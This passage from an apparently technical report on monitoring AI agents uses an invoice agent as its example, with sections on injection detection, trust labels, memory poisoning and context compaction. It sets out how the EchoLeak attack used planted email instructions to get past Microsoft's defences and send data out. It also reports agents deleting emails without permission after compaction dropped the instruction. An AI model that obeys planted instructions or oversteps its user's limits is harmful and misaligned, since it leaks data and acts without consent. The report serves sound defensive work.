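On office tasks, the limits barely reduced one model's success rate and raised the other's, presumably because they stopped attacks from derailing the work. Success fell most on the three AgentDyn sets, where tasks are open-ended and instructions from third parties may be legitimate. On those sets, MetaPermit reduced MiniMax's successes by between a third and a half, and Qwen's by more than 70%. Two rival defences did worse and completed almost none of the shopping tasks. All of these figures come from runs with a planted attack, so they don't show how the limits affect success when there is no attack.

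Zhang and colleagues tested limits on tool use without an attacker. When they put the exact list of necessary tools in the prompt, the ratio of calls made to calls needed fell to 0.96, and the models still called 95% of the tools they needed. An accurate narrow scope therefore did no visible harm, though the test didn't check whether the models finished their tasks. When Zhang and colleagues added unnecessary tools to the list, excess calls rose roughly in proportion, so listing extra tools as a precaution loses much of the benefit.

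Without the exact list, every method involved a trade-off. Zhang and colleagues had the model review its planned calls and delete those it couldn't justify from the user's words. On moderately specific and vague requests, this reduced the exposure of personal data by 43%, but it also lowered the share of needed tools that the models called from 94% to 89%. Asking only for a justification, without the deletion, made the excess slightly worse, so requiring an agent to explain why it needs each file probably won't reduce the number of files it reads.

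People also judged 340 of the excess calls. They didn't want 71.2% of them, were neutral about 17.0%, and wanted 11.8%. They wanted 15.6% of the calls made for vague requests and none of those made for precise requests, although the precise group had only 30 calls. If a monitor blocked everything outside the literal request, about one in six of the calls it blocked for vague requests would have been useful.

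The objection is therefore weak for the invoice agent, which does the same task 200 times a day with the same four classes of data. The company can block undeclared classes and let the agent pass an invoice to a clerk when it lacks data it needs. For an open-ended assistant, blocking would probably be too disruptive, so it may be better to allow and log most reading, and require approval only for sensitive classes and for actions. In either case, the company should keep a record of refusals. If the invoice agent requests contracts thirty times in a month and the clerk grants every request, the declaration is too narrow and the owner should broaden it.

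## Detecting content planted by an attacker

An agent can stay within its declared data classes and still do what an outsider wants. The invoice agent, for example, has to read invoices that suppliers write. Narrow permissions limit the damage, but they don't show whether anyone has planted anything. To detect planted content, a company has to examine the text, its source, or what the agent did after reading it.

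### How planted text arrives

An attacker who plants text by email needs only the address of a mailbox that the agent reads. The text reaches the model when the agent opens the email or a search returns it. A planted document has to be in a location the search tool covers, such as the portal folder in run B, and it reaches the model only when a query matches it. In both cases the text enters the context as an observation, so the harness can inspect it before the model reads it and label it as coming from outside.

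The harness puts tool descriptions in every prompt, so one altered description can influence every run, whatever the user asked for. Comparing its hash with the one recorded at approval reveals the change, but doesn't detect a description that was already malicious when the company approved the tool.

Agents that work from screenshots can read planted text that no text filter examines. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which agents clicked, in most trials, on deceptive pop-ups that people would have recognised and ignored. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups didn't help. Shah and Kathrotia also cite an attack on agents that manage computer systems. Outsiders sent requests that left misleading entries in the systems' monitoring data, and the agents acted on those entries. Trust labels should depend on who can influence the content, so a company shouldn't trust such data just because its own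 servers wrote it.

One agent can also pass planted text to another. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026), a survey of attacks, notes that a malicious web page can affect agents that never opened it, if they rely on another agent's summary or extracted data.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider extract company data by sending an employee an email. Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Aim published the details only in June, after the fix, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability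 Database scored it at 7.5.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the attack for Aim Labs. In outline, it went as follows:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email. The employee didn't have to click on anything in it.
2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot searched the employee's mailbox, files and chats, and the results included the email alongside internal documents.
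3. Following the email's instructions, the model picked out sensitive information from its context and put it into a web address in its answer.
4. The employee's browser loaded that address automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

With EchoLeak, Aim Labs got past three Microsoft defenses: a classifier to stop injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of sites the page could contact. Neither Aim Labs nor Microsoft knew of any customer who had been attacked, so EchoLeak shows that such an attack was possible but not how often it happens.

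An access log would have contained little to investigate:

| What happened | Access log | Context log |
|---|---|---|
| The search returned the email with internal documents | Copilot opened items the employee was entitled to open | The text of each item, with a label marking one as coming from outside |
| The model put confidential information into a web address | Nothing | The answer, if the log keeps answers |
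| The browser loaded the address | Nothing | Nothing |

The access log might have listed the email, but only as one of many items Copilot opened for that employee. With a context log, an investigator could have read the instructions in the email and confirmed that the model had received them in the same call as the confidential documents. The investigator could then have compared the web address in the answer with those documents. To prove that the data left the company, the investigator would also have needed a record of the browser's request.

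Ravia reports that the attacker could also get Copilot to leave their email out of the sources it cited, so an employee who checked those sources would have found only genuine documents.

In practice, only Microsoft could have kept the full context log, because it runs Copilot's harness. Ravia says that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells protection against such attacks, but the claim is plausible for a flaw inside a hosted service.

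Network records can also miss an attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. Hidden instructions in an email told the agent to find sensitive data in the user's Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The agent made the request from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in any log on the user's computer or company network.

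### What Aim Labs meant by "scope violation"

Aim Labs classifies EchoLeak as an "LLM scope violation", which is different from scope creep. Ravia defines an LLM scope violation as an attacker's instructions in untrusted input making the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. "Scope" here refers to what the email should be able to influence, and an email from outside the company shouldn't be able to direct what happens to data from inside it.

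Scope creep concerns the agent's task and can happen without an attacker. Copilot had the same permissions before and after the EchoLeak email arrived, so the attack did not depend on expanded access.

The measures from the previous section could therefore miss a scope violation. Suppose an invoice tells the agent to include another supplier's bank details in its reply. The agent already needs the supplier register, so it reads nothing outside its four declared classes and the outside share stays at zero. Scope creep can still make planted content more harmful, because an agent that has read more than it needs gives an attacker more to steal.

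### Memory separates the harmful read from the harmful act

In EchoLeak, the model read the email and leaked the data in one call, but an agent with persistent memory can read planted text in one session and act on it in another. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) divides such an attack into an injection phase and a trigger phase. In its example, a user asks an agent a harmless question about an outside source, and the agent stores a rule hidden in that source. When the user later asks for a new calendar event, the stored rule leads the agent to invite the attacker's account too.

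A monitor that examines one session at a time can miss both halves of the attack. In the first session, the agent answers the question correctly and does nothing harmful. In the second, the user's request is genuine and no outside document appears. The only suspicious item is a memory, which the harness may have labelled as the agent's own work.

*Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often web agents act on such memories. The study used sandboxed copies of a shop, a classified-ads site and a forum, with about 280 pairs of related tasks. In task A, the agent worked on one site, where a product description or post contained a planted instruction that applied only to a later visit to a different site. In task B, the agent worked on that second site with the complete record of task A in its context. The attack succeeded if the agent then followed the instruction,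 for example by posting a glowing product review.

Success rates differed widely between models:

- **GPT-OSS-120B:** 19.5%.
- **Qwen3.5-122B:** under 3% for every version of the attack tested under normal conditions.
- **GPT-5-mini:** 3.6% under normal conditions, and 32.5% when the website malfunctioned, for example by ignoring clicks or showing garbled text.
- **GPT-5.2:** 23.4% with the same malfunctions, although it was better than GPT-5-mini at the tasks themselves.

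A company can't assume that a more capable model will be safer. Agents were more likely to follow planted instructions when malfunctions occurred, so runs with many failed actions deserve closer scrutiny from monitoring staff.

In a version where the agents browsed freely during task A, they came across the planted text in 58–78% of runs but acted on it during that task in fewer than 1%. Monitoring their actions in the first session would therefore have revealed almost no sign of the attack.

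These rates are probably higher than the overall risk in real use. Zou and colleagues put the poisoned record directly into the context for task B, so they measured how a model responds after recalling the planted text, not whether a memory system would recall it. They also stored raw records, whereas many products store summaries, which might drop the instruction or make it look more official. They tested no defences, and newer models may behave differently.

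For the invoice agent, suppose a supplier's email in September says that its bank account will change in October. The agent saves this as a note, and in October it pays an invoice to the new account. If the email was fraudulent, the October session contains a poisoned memory among otherwise ordinary documents. Several measures would help to detect this:

- **Keep the source label on the memory.** The note should carry the label "outside party", because that is who supplied the claim. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which memories came to carry more authority than their sources warranted in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions that followed.
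- **Scan again at recall.** Zou and colleagues point out that a check at the start of a task misses malicious content that the agent later retrieves from memory. Scanning at recall also gives an improved detector a second chance at old text.
- **Keep the original as long as the memory.** Shah and Kathrotia say that the harness must keep any part of a session that feeds a memory for the life of that memory. A blanket rule to delete ordinary text after 30 days would destroy the September email before an investigator needed it.
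- **Follow planted text forwards.** When someone finds a hostile email, the company should use lineage to find every memory made from it. The audit queries that Li and colleagues propose include such a forward search as well as the search backwards from an action.

### Scanning each segment

The most direct way to detect planted instructions is to scan every segment for them. A classifier, usually a small language model, scores each segment by how likely it is to contain an attack. If the score exceeds a threshold, the harness can block the segment, remove the suspicious part, or let the whole segment through and flag it in the log. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

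A harness that stores segments by content hash can scan each distinct text once and reuse the result. In the 40-call run described earlier, it would scan 88,000 tokens instead of nearly two million. The company has to scan stored texts again when it updates the classifier.

A classifier's recall is the share of hostile segments it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless segments it flags. LLMTrace, a system in which four detectors vote on each request, was tested on 153 texts. It caught 63 of the 79 hostile texts (79.7% recall) and wrongly flagged about 3 of the 74 harmless ones (a 4% false-positive rate). It took about 1.5 seconds per request, which would matter in a run with 40 calls. Shah and Kathrotia report a median scanning time of only 8.3 milliseconds for AEGIS, the firewall described earlier, but AEGIS examines what the agent is about to do, not what it has read.

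The subject of a text can also set off false alarms. In one test, Meta's classifier Prompt Guard flagged 99.1% of harmless inputs on security topics, so its alerts would be of little use for monitoring a security team's emails. Levine and colleagues had a similar problem at Datadog with agents that grade other agents' conversations. Those conversations may contain text that looks like an attack, but the grading agent can't call tools or act for a user, so Datadog evaluates such agents separately to avoid needless alerts.

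EchoLeak shows why recall is hard to guarantee. Ravia notes that the instructions in the email could pass for instructions to the employee who received it, so they are inherently hard to recognise as an attack on an AI system. He also says that good collections of real attacks for training classifiers are scarce. Detectors in general do worse against attackers who adapt to them, so a result on a fixed test set is best read as an upper limit on performance against such attackers.

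A classifier for instructions also misses plain lies, such as a made-up "delivery confirmation" in run B.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an excellent classifier produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's agents read a million segments a day, of which 10 are hostile, and that its classifier has 95% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate, which is considerably better than LLMTrace's performance in its test.

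- True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
- Share of alarms that are true: 9.5 ÷ 5,009.5 ≈ 0.19%

About one alarm in 530 is real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alarm, reviewing a day's alarms takes 417 hours, which would occupy 52 people for an eight-hour day. A false-positive rate of 4% would produce about 40,000 false alarms a day.

Higher recall would barely help, since perfect recall would add only half a true alarm a day. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 before true and false alarms were roughly equal in number. Showing that a detector's rate is that low would require a test on about 300,000 harmless texts with no false alarms, so a vendor that has tested on only a few hundred can't support such a claim.

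The calculation is less discouraging if the harness responds to flags automatically. It could withhold a flagged segment from the invoice agent and pass the invoice to a clerk. If the agent reads a few hundred documents a day, the clerk would have to look at only a few invoices. A company with a million segments a day can treat the flag as one piece of evidence among several.

### Rules over sequences

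A sequence rule raises an alarm only when several events occur together. Willison (2025), commenting on EchoLeak, names three conditions that make this kind of data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. None is unusual alone, and an agent that reads email and answers questions about company files meets the first two in normal use.

Levine and colleagues built a rule at Datadog that matches when a session contains both a prompt flagged for attempted data theft and sensitive tool output. They limited "sensitive" to credentials and certain kinds of personal data, because including something as common as an email address would make the rule match routine work. A match shows only that a theft may have been possible. To confirm that data left the company, analysts need a further event, such as an answer that exposed the sensitive data or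 a network request that sent it out. Levine and colleagues don't report how many alarms the rule raises or how many are false.

Suppose such a rule keeps one in 500 of the classifier's false alarms and 80% of its true ones:

| Per day (illustrative) | Classifier alone | Classifier and sequence rule |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 0.19% | 43% |
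| Attacks missed, out of 10 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Analysts' time at five minutes each | 417 hours | 1.5 hours |

The company misses about two more attacks a day, but its staff can now investigate every alarm. Few companies could examine 5,000 alarms a day, so most of the classifier's 9.5 true alarms would have gone unread.

This improvement depends on the second event being rare. The invoice agent reads bank details in every run, so a rule that pairs flagged text with reading bank details would remove none of the agent's false alarms. A better second event would be a payment to an account that isn't in the supplier register, or a message to an address the company has never used. Before buying or building a rule, a company should count how often the second event happens in ordinary sessions.

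A rule that starts from a flagged text also misses any attack the classifier misses. It would probably have missed EchoLeak, because Microsoft's classifier failed to catch the email. A rule based on the sources of the text doesn't depend on the classifier. It could look for a call whose context contains both outside text and confidential text, followed by an answer with a web address that includes part of the confidential text. Outside text and confidential text are both routine in Copilot's context, but an address containing confidential text should be rare. If the model encodes the stolen text, a simple comparison won't detect it, so the rule might have to flag any long, unfamiliar address.

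Rules that cover only a single session will miss attacks through memory. If the harness records which segment each memory came from, a rule can apply that segment's flag to the memory when the agent recalls it. In the bank account example, the flag on the September email would then count towards an alarm in October.

The evidence on sequence rules is mixed. Shah and Kathrotia report that in a replay study by Kekatos and colleagues, general rules caught most attack chains but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because of the missing approvals and times described earlier. They cite another study in which one fixed set of rules covered many attacks on some models and few on others. Rules work well when attacks follow a few recurring patterns, and those patterns seem to depend on the model, so a company should retest its rules whenever it changes the model.

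### Trust labels carried to the action

Classifiers and the rules built on them try to recognise hostile text. A harness can avoid having to recognise it by tracking which text is untrusted and restricting what that text may influence. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that takes this approach.

FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything made from several sources is trusted only if all of them are. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. A text made from two documents may go only to people who may read both:

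{accounts, legal} ∩ {accounts, personnel} = {accounts}

Suppose the accounts and legal departments may read a contract, and the accounts and personnel departments may read a pay sheet. If the agent combines the two documents, only accounts may see the result.

A basic version of the system checks these labels before each tool call. One rule allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if no untrusted text has influenced the call. Another allows data to be sent only if every possible recipient is on the data's list of permitted readers. Both checks are deterministic, so the wording of planted text can't get a call past them.

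The difficulty is that an agent becomes untrusted as soon as it reads one email. FIDES postpones this as follows:

1. When a tool returns data that is less trusted than the context so far, the harness stores it in a variable. The model sees only the variable's name.
2. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, for instance to forward an email to a clerk.
3. If someone has to read the content, a second model does so. This model has no tools, so instructions in the text can't make it act.
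4. The second model's answer goes into another variable. The harness can restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no.
5. The main model may open a variable if it has to. Its context then takes on the variable's label, and the rules limit what it can do from that point on.

Limiting an answer to yes or no prevents it from containing an instruction. An attacker could still cause the wrong answer, but not an action that nobody had planned. A company can therefore let an untrusted yes or no trigger certain actions without letting untrusted free text do the same.

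For the invoice agent, the second model would extract the order number, quantity and amount from the invoice. Ordinary code would compare them with the purchase order and the warehouse's receipt, and the account number for the payment would come from the supplier register. The supplier's "delivery confirmation" in run B would have the label "outside party", so it could not count as a receipt, whether or not it was false.

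#### What FIDES stopped, and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. In their tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded with the label checks on. AgentDojo's scoring still counted a few successes with the checks on, but the researchers inspected these by hand and found that the rules had blocked or deliberately allowed the action, or that the attack had only changed some text.

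The checks also stopped a good deal of legitimate work. These are the shares of tasks completed when no attack was under way (the averages are simple means of the four rows):

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
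| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues state that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, which ran under the same checks. FIDES's completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent with no checks. A buyer should ask which comparison a vendor is using.

Some of the failures were intended. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. Others were mistakes by GPT-4o, which confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. Switching to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 raised the share of travel tasks completed from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, so current ones would probably fail fewer tasks, but they still couldn't complete those that the rules prohibit.

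A company can estimate its own loss from how often its agent's next step depends on the content of untrusted text. In AgentDojo, it did in 5% of office tasks but more than 40% of banking and Slack tasks.

A much simpler defence was nearly as effective without any labels. Before the agent read anything, a model removed the tools that the task didn't need. This reduced successful attacks from 152 to 20, which is a good reason to give agents narrow permissions. FIDES stopped every attack with its label checks on, but let 21 through without them.

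The result of zero also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues applied the untrusted label to every field that the benchmark's attacks used. A real company has to guess which fields an attacker might use, and a field wrongly labelled as trusted gets no protection. FIDES also treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a company has to check those separately.

By default, FIDES checks tool calls but not answers to the user. EchoLeak leaked data through an answer that caused the browser to send a network request. Costa and colleagues note that the harness can also check answers when necessary. It should do so for any assistant whose answers appear in a browser.

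FIDES doesn't check whether content is true. Planted text can still make the second model write a false or empty summary, which FIDES may then send to a colleague. An observer might also infer something about private data from which tools the agent calls, because the rules restrict only direct copying.

#### RTBAS

RTBAS, another 2025 system, uses models to judge which earlier text an action depends on. Shah and Kathrotia report that it prevented all targeted attacks on AgentDojo while completing slightly fewer tasks. If the invoice agent has read ten emails but its next call depends only on a warehouse receipt, this judgment can keep the emails' labels from blocking the call.

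That should let the agent finish more of its work than a rule that counts everything in the context would. However, the guarantee is weaker, because a model can misjudge a dependency, and planted text can mislead it, as with any model-based check.

### When everything counts as untrusted

Labels stop being useful if they spread to everything. In the AgentDojo test, the ordinary agent completed 93.3% of Slack tasks without checks and 20.0% with them, because one outside message made the whole context untrusted. Compaction spreads the untrusted label further, as described earlier, and a memory made from an untrusted summary carries it into later sessions.

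If a company uses labels only to raise alarms, the agents keep working but the alarms become meaningless. The invoice agent reads an outside email in every run, so a rule that flags each payment made after reading outside text would flag every payment. There are several ways to keep labels informative:

- **Label fields separately.** In an email, the mail server can vouch for the delivery time even if the sender wrote everything else. Costa and colleagues label individual fields, so the model can see the trusted ones while the rest stay in variables.
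- **Check the arguments that matter.** FIDES can require a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted text in its body. For a payment, the account number has to come from the supplier register, but the invoice number can come from the invoice.
- **Keep outside text out of summaries.** Besides using separate summaries or placeholders, as described earlier, a harness can leave untrusted tool results in variables. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test on coding tasks in which placeholders solved as many problems as summaries, at lower cost.
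- **Count only what influenced the answer.** Costa and colleagues mention a method that identifies which messages influenced a response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. The new response needs only their labels. This costs extra model calls.
- **Start again often.** If the harness gives each invoice a fresh context, one supplier's email can't affect the label on another supplier's payment. This only works if nothing passes between the runs through memory.
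- **Let a trusted check raise the label.** A clerk who telephones the supplier on a known number can confirm a new bank account, and the harness can then record it as trusted, with the clerk's name. If the clerk approves whatever appears on the screen, the label records a confirmation that never took place.

The best first steps for the invoice agent would be checking the payment's arguments and starting each invoice with a fresh context. Both take little effort and don't depend on recognising an attack. A general assistant has no short list of important arguments to check, so its owner will probably have to rely more on sequence rules and accept that some attacks will get through.

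## Detecting the agent's own errors and lost instructions

Classifiers and trust labels are meant for text from outside, so they won't reveal a false note that the agent wrote itself, or an instruction from the company's staff that was left out of a summary. Either can lead to a wrong payment even when there is no attacker. To find these errors, a company has to compare what the agent wrote with what the agent had read.

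### How a mistake becomes a fact

In the earlier example, the invoice agent misread a receipt for 14 pumps and wrote the note "40 received". The harness puts that note into every later prompt. While the receipt is still in the context, the model may notice the contradiction. Once compaction removes the receipt, only the note remains, and it looks exactly like a correct one. The next summary may turn it into "delivery complete", and the agent may save that to memory for later sessions.

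Google DeepMind saw this happen in an agent that played Pokémon. Its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), presents the project as an example of the complex agents people can build with its models. Bhavsar quotes the DeepMind team as saying that false information about the game had entered many parts of the context, including the goals and the summary, and "can often take a very long time to undo". An error in the goals is especially harmful because the agent consults them at every decision. Bhavsar adds that the agent would chase impossible objectives for dozens of turns, but gives no source for that number.

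An agent pursuing an impossible goal in a game fails repeatedly, and a monitor can count the failures. The invoice agent gets no such signal, because the payment goes through whether or not the pumps arrived.

### Linking each statement to what the agent read

The first check is on the agent's notes and summaries. The harness can require the model to attach a segment identifier to every factual statement, as in "40 received [seg-0022]". A script then does the following:

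1. It confirms that the identifier belongs to something the agent observed, such as an email or a tool result. If the statement cites an earlier summary, the script follows the recorded links back to an observation.
2. It searches that observation for every number, date and order number in the statement.
3. It marks statements without a valid link as the agent's own inferences. The agent may use them for planning, but not as grounds for a payment.

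If the receipt contains "14" and no "40", step 2 catches the error. But many receipts also print the quantity ordered, so the search would find "40" there and pass the note. For the few values that decide a payment, the harness itself should therefore copy the "quantity received" field from the warehouse's data into the notes.

Each goal also needs links to the request it serves and to whatever the agent saw that makes it achievable. The model writes all these links, so it can cite the wrong segment. A reviewer can use a valid link to find where to look, but the link doesn't prove the statement.

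### What compaction drops

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested what happens when a summary loses an instruction. They asked an agent to review a mailbox and suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act until they said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, they sent a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions.

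The summary kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of them (8%). It deleted emails in 28 of the other 75 sessions (37%). When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Keeping an instruction in the context therefore helps a great deal but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam.

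The same researchers built ConPACT, a larger test of side constraints, which are instructions about how to do a task that stay in force for the rest of the session. They wrote 15 of them, such as "draft emails but let me send them", and inserted each into 50 long histories from each of three settings. After compaction, a model judged whether the constraint was still there. On average, the compaction methods kept 17% of the constraints.

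That average is a poor forecast for any particular system. It matches the plain mean of 24 combinations of method and setting, and a quarter of those used methods that cut text without summarising it and kept almost nothing. Results for two of the models show how much the rates varied:

| Model and compaction prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
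| gpt-oss-120b, prompt with a section for constraints | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt with a section for constraints | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini's task was also harder, because its histories were about 220,000 tokens long and the others were about 100,000. The invoice agent most resembles the tool-use setting, so a good model with a good prompt might keep most of the agent's constraints. A company can measure this by inserting known constraints into recorded runs, compacting the runs and counting how many constraints remain.

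The losses also occurred with real constraints, not just those planted for the test. Wang and colleagues collected 126 from software bug reports, and none of the six methods they tried kept more than 28.6% of them.

Older instructions are more likely to be lost in compaction. In the tool-use setting, with gpt-oss-120b and the better prompt, 36% of constraints survived if they were in the user's first message, 57% if they were in the middle, and 80% if they were in the last message. These tests measured one compaction at a time, but long sessions go through several. If each compaction independently had a 90% chance of keeping a constraint, 59% of constraints would survive five compactions.

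### A spending limit that disappears

Suppose the finance manager writes in the morning, "Process today's invoices. Approve at most €50,000 in total today, and send me anything beyond that." The harness compacts the context that afternoon. All figures are illustrative.

| | Before compaction | After compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Process today's invoices | Process today's invoices |
| Spending limit | €50,000 in total today; the rest goes to the manager | Missing |
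| Approved so far | €46,200, with each payment listed | €46,200 |
| Next invoice | INV-4502, €9,300 | INV-4502, €9,300 |

The agent approves INV-4502, which brings the day's total to €55,500. The payment itself looks correct because the invoice matches the order and the receipt.

To catch the loss, the harness needs a list of the user's constraints from before compaction. The simplest comparison searches the summary for the limit's amount. How well this works depends on how the summary went wrong:

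| What the summary contains | Search for "50,000" | Model that compares meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the limit | Catches it | Should catch it |
| "The manager mentioned €50,000 for today" | Misses it | Should catch it |
| "Limit of €50,000 per invoice" | Misses it | Should catch it if the question covers scope |
| "Limit of fifty thousand euros in total today" | Raises a false alarm | Should accept it |

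It is safer not to depend on the summary. If the payment tool keeps its own running total, it can add €46,200 and €9,300 and reject the payment because the sum exceeds the limit. This works for any constraint that can be written as code, but not for an instruction such as "be careful with new suppliers".

For instructions of that kind, Wang and colleagues tested an extractor that builds a pinned list of constraints like the one described earlier. A small model reads each user message as it arrives, and at compaction the harness places the list after the summary. The list contained 90–95% of the constraints, depending on the setting. Adding a sentence to the compaction prompt that asks for constraints kept far fewer of them. In the chat setting, it raised the share kept from 1.3% to 24.8% with one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another.

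The position of the list also helps. The model chose the compliant answer to 59–71% of two-option questions when it had the uncompacted history with the constraint in the first message, and to 93–96% when the extracted list was at the end of a compacted context. A company might therefore repeat important constraints near the end of the prompt even when it doesn't compact.

The extractor was weakest on constraints about actions, the kind that would stop a payment, and kept 88% of them. It also adds new constraints and skips duplicates but never removes any, so the harness needs a way to remove constraints that have lapsed. Otherwise, an expired spending limit could block later payments.

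### When a memory loses the limits on its use

A memory can repeat a claim accurately and still mislead the agent about what the claim permits. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this authority collapse in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, using 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user makes it, while in the other it comes only from a source such as an outside document, a tool or the assistant, and the user never adopts it. A later task calls for an action based on the claim, and only the user's statement would authorise that action.

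The study tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from existing memory systems, with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one memory implied more authority than its source had. The remaining combination avoided this fault only because it stored none of the unauthorised claims.

A combination counted among the 48 if it had even one such case in 350, so the rates are more informative. The share of unauthorised claims stored without their limits ranged from 2.6% to 44.3%, with an average of 17.8% across all 49 combinations. The memory systems left out another 74.0% of these claims and stored only 8.2% with their limits intact. About two thirds of the unauthorised claims they stored had therefore lost their limits.

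Zhan and colleagues then gave agents such memories directly and compared several ways of presenting them:

| What the agent received | Prohibited actions taken | Permitted actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with a separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |

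When given only the claim, the agents couldn't tell a prohibited action from a permitted one. Naming the source in the text helped only a little, although a person would probably have understood it. Adding a separate label for how they could use the claim worked far better.

In a test of the whole process, a model predicted the labels when the system stored the memories. Prohibited actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, and the number of permitted actions barely changed (139 and 140). The test used only one combination of models, and zero in 350 is consistent with a true rate of almost 1%.

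A company would have to adapt this study's labelling policy, which let users authorise actions but did not let tools do so. The invoice agent's warehouse system is a tool, but its receipts should authorise a payment. The agent's own note "40 received" should never authorise one, even if the agent has high confidence in it.

### Notes from other agents

An agent that reads another agent's notes or summary usually can't see what that agent read, so it can't check the text for errors against the original evidence.

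An AAIF announcement for a conference on agents describes a test by Shub Argha of the company Arcade.dev. In the test, a warning that stored context came from another agent reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. AAIF doesn't say which models were tested, how many runs there were or what counted as contamination, so the figures are weak evidence for anything beyond the direction of the effect. Even if they are accurate, more than a third of the contamination remained, and AAIF calls the warning "a terrible security boundary".

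Zhan and colleagues' general warning about unreliable memory may also have made agents ignore good notes. Permitted actions fell by about as much as prohibited ones when the warning was added. The agents had become more reluctant to use memory without getting better at judging it. A test of such warnings should therefore count the useful notes that agents ignore as well as the bad ones.

AAIF recommends recording who wrote each note and when, linking it to the versions of the files that existed at the time, and limiting its use according to risk. The invoice agent could then use another agent's note to explain a delay to a supplier, but would have to check the warehouse's records before paying.

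### Dating and expiring memories

A memory that was correct when the agent stored it can later become false. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks in which the correct tool changed without notice. After the change, a system that kept all its old memories active succeeded in 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for a system with no memory. The TEPA system, which withdraws memories that new evidence contradicts, reached 95.0%.

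These simulations used programs with fixed rules instead of a language model. They show the damage when an agent acts on outdated memories, but not how often a real model would do so. In another test, a real model answered questions about facts that had been updated. It answered 58.3% correctly with all the old facts available and 89.0% with TEPA. Replacing each old fact with the newest one did equally well.

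Zhou and colleagues give a condition under which memory does more harm than good. Let *ξ* be the probability that an outdated memory enters the prompt, *η* the probability that the agent then follows it, and *b* the improvement in the success rate from memories that are still correct. The agent would do better with no memory if

*ξη* > *b*

For example, if outdated memories enter half of all prompts and the agent follows them 80% of the time, they spoil 40% of tasks. Memory would then have to raise the success rate by more than 40 percentage points to be worth having.

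TEPA files each memory under a subject, such as one supplier's delivery habits, and counts the results that support or contradict it. By default it needs at least three recent results before it withdraws a memory. That is too slow for payments, since each of those results could be a wrong payment. Expiry dates don't depend on anything going wrong first. The harness can handle them as follows:

1. It stores each memory with its subject, the date of the original observation and an expiry date.
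2. When it loads memories, it leaves out expired ones and keeps only the newest on each subject, provided that the newer source has the authority to replace the older one.
3. It keeps withdrawn memories in an archive, so that an auditor can see what the agent relied on earlier.

The harness has to date each note by when the observation was made. If it used the date of the last rewrite, consolidation in October could make a note from March look new. How long a note should last depends on its subject. A note that a supplier ships in two parts might last 90 days, but the agent should look up a bank account in the supplier register every time. An expiry date can't detect that a fact changed before the note expired.

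### Replaying from the last sound state

When someone finds a false note, deleting it isn't enough, because later summaries, memories and sub-agents may have copied it. The company has to return the agent to a state from before the error:

1. Find the first segment that contains the false statement, and go back to the model call that produced it.
2. Restore the notes, history and memory as they were before that call, and remove anything that other agents or sessions derived from the error.
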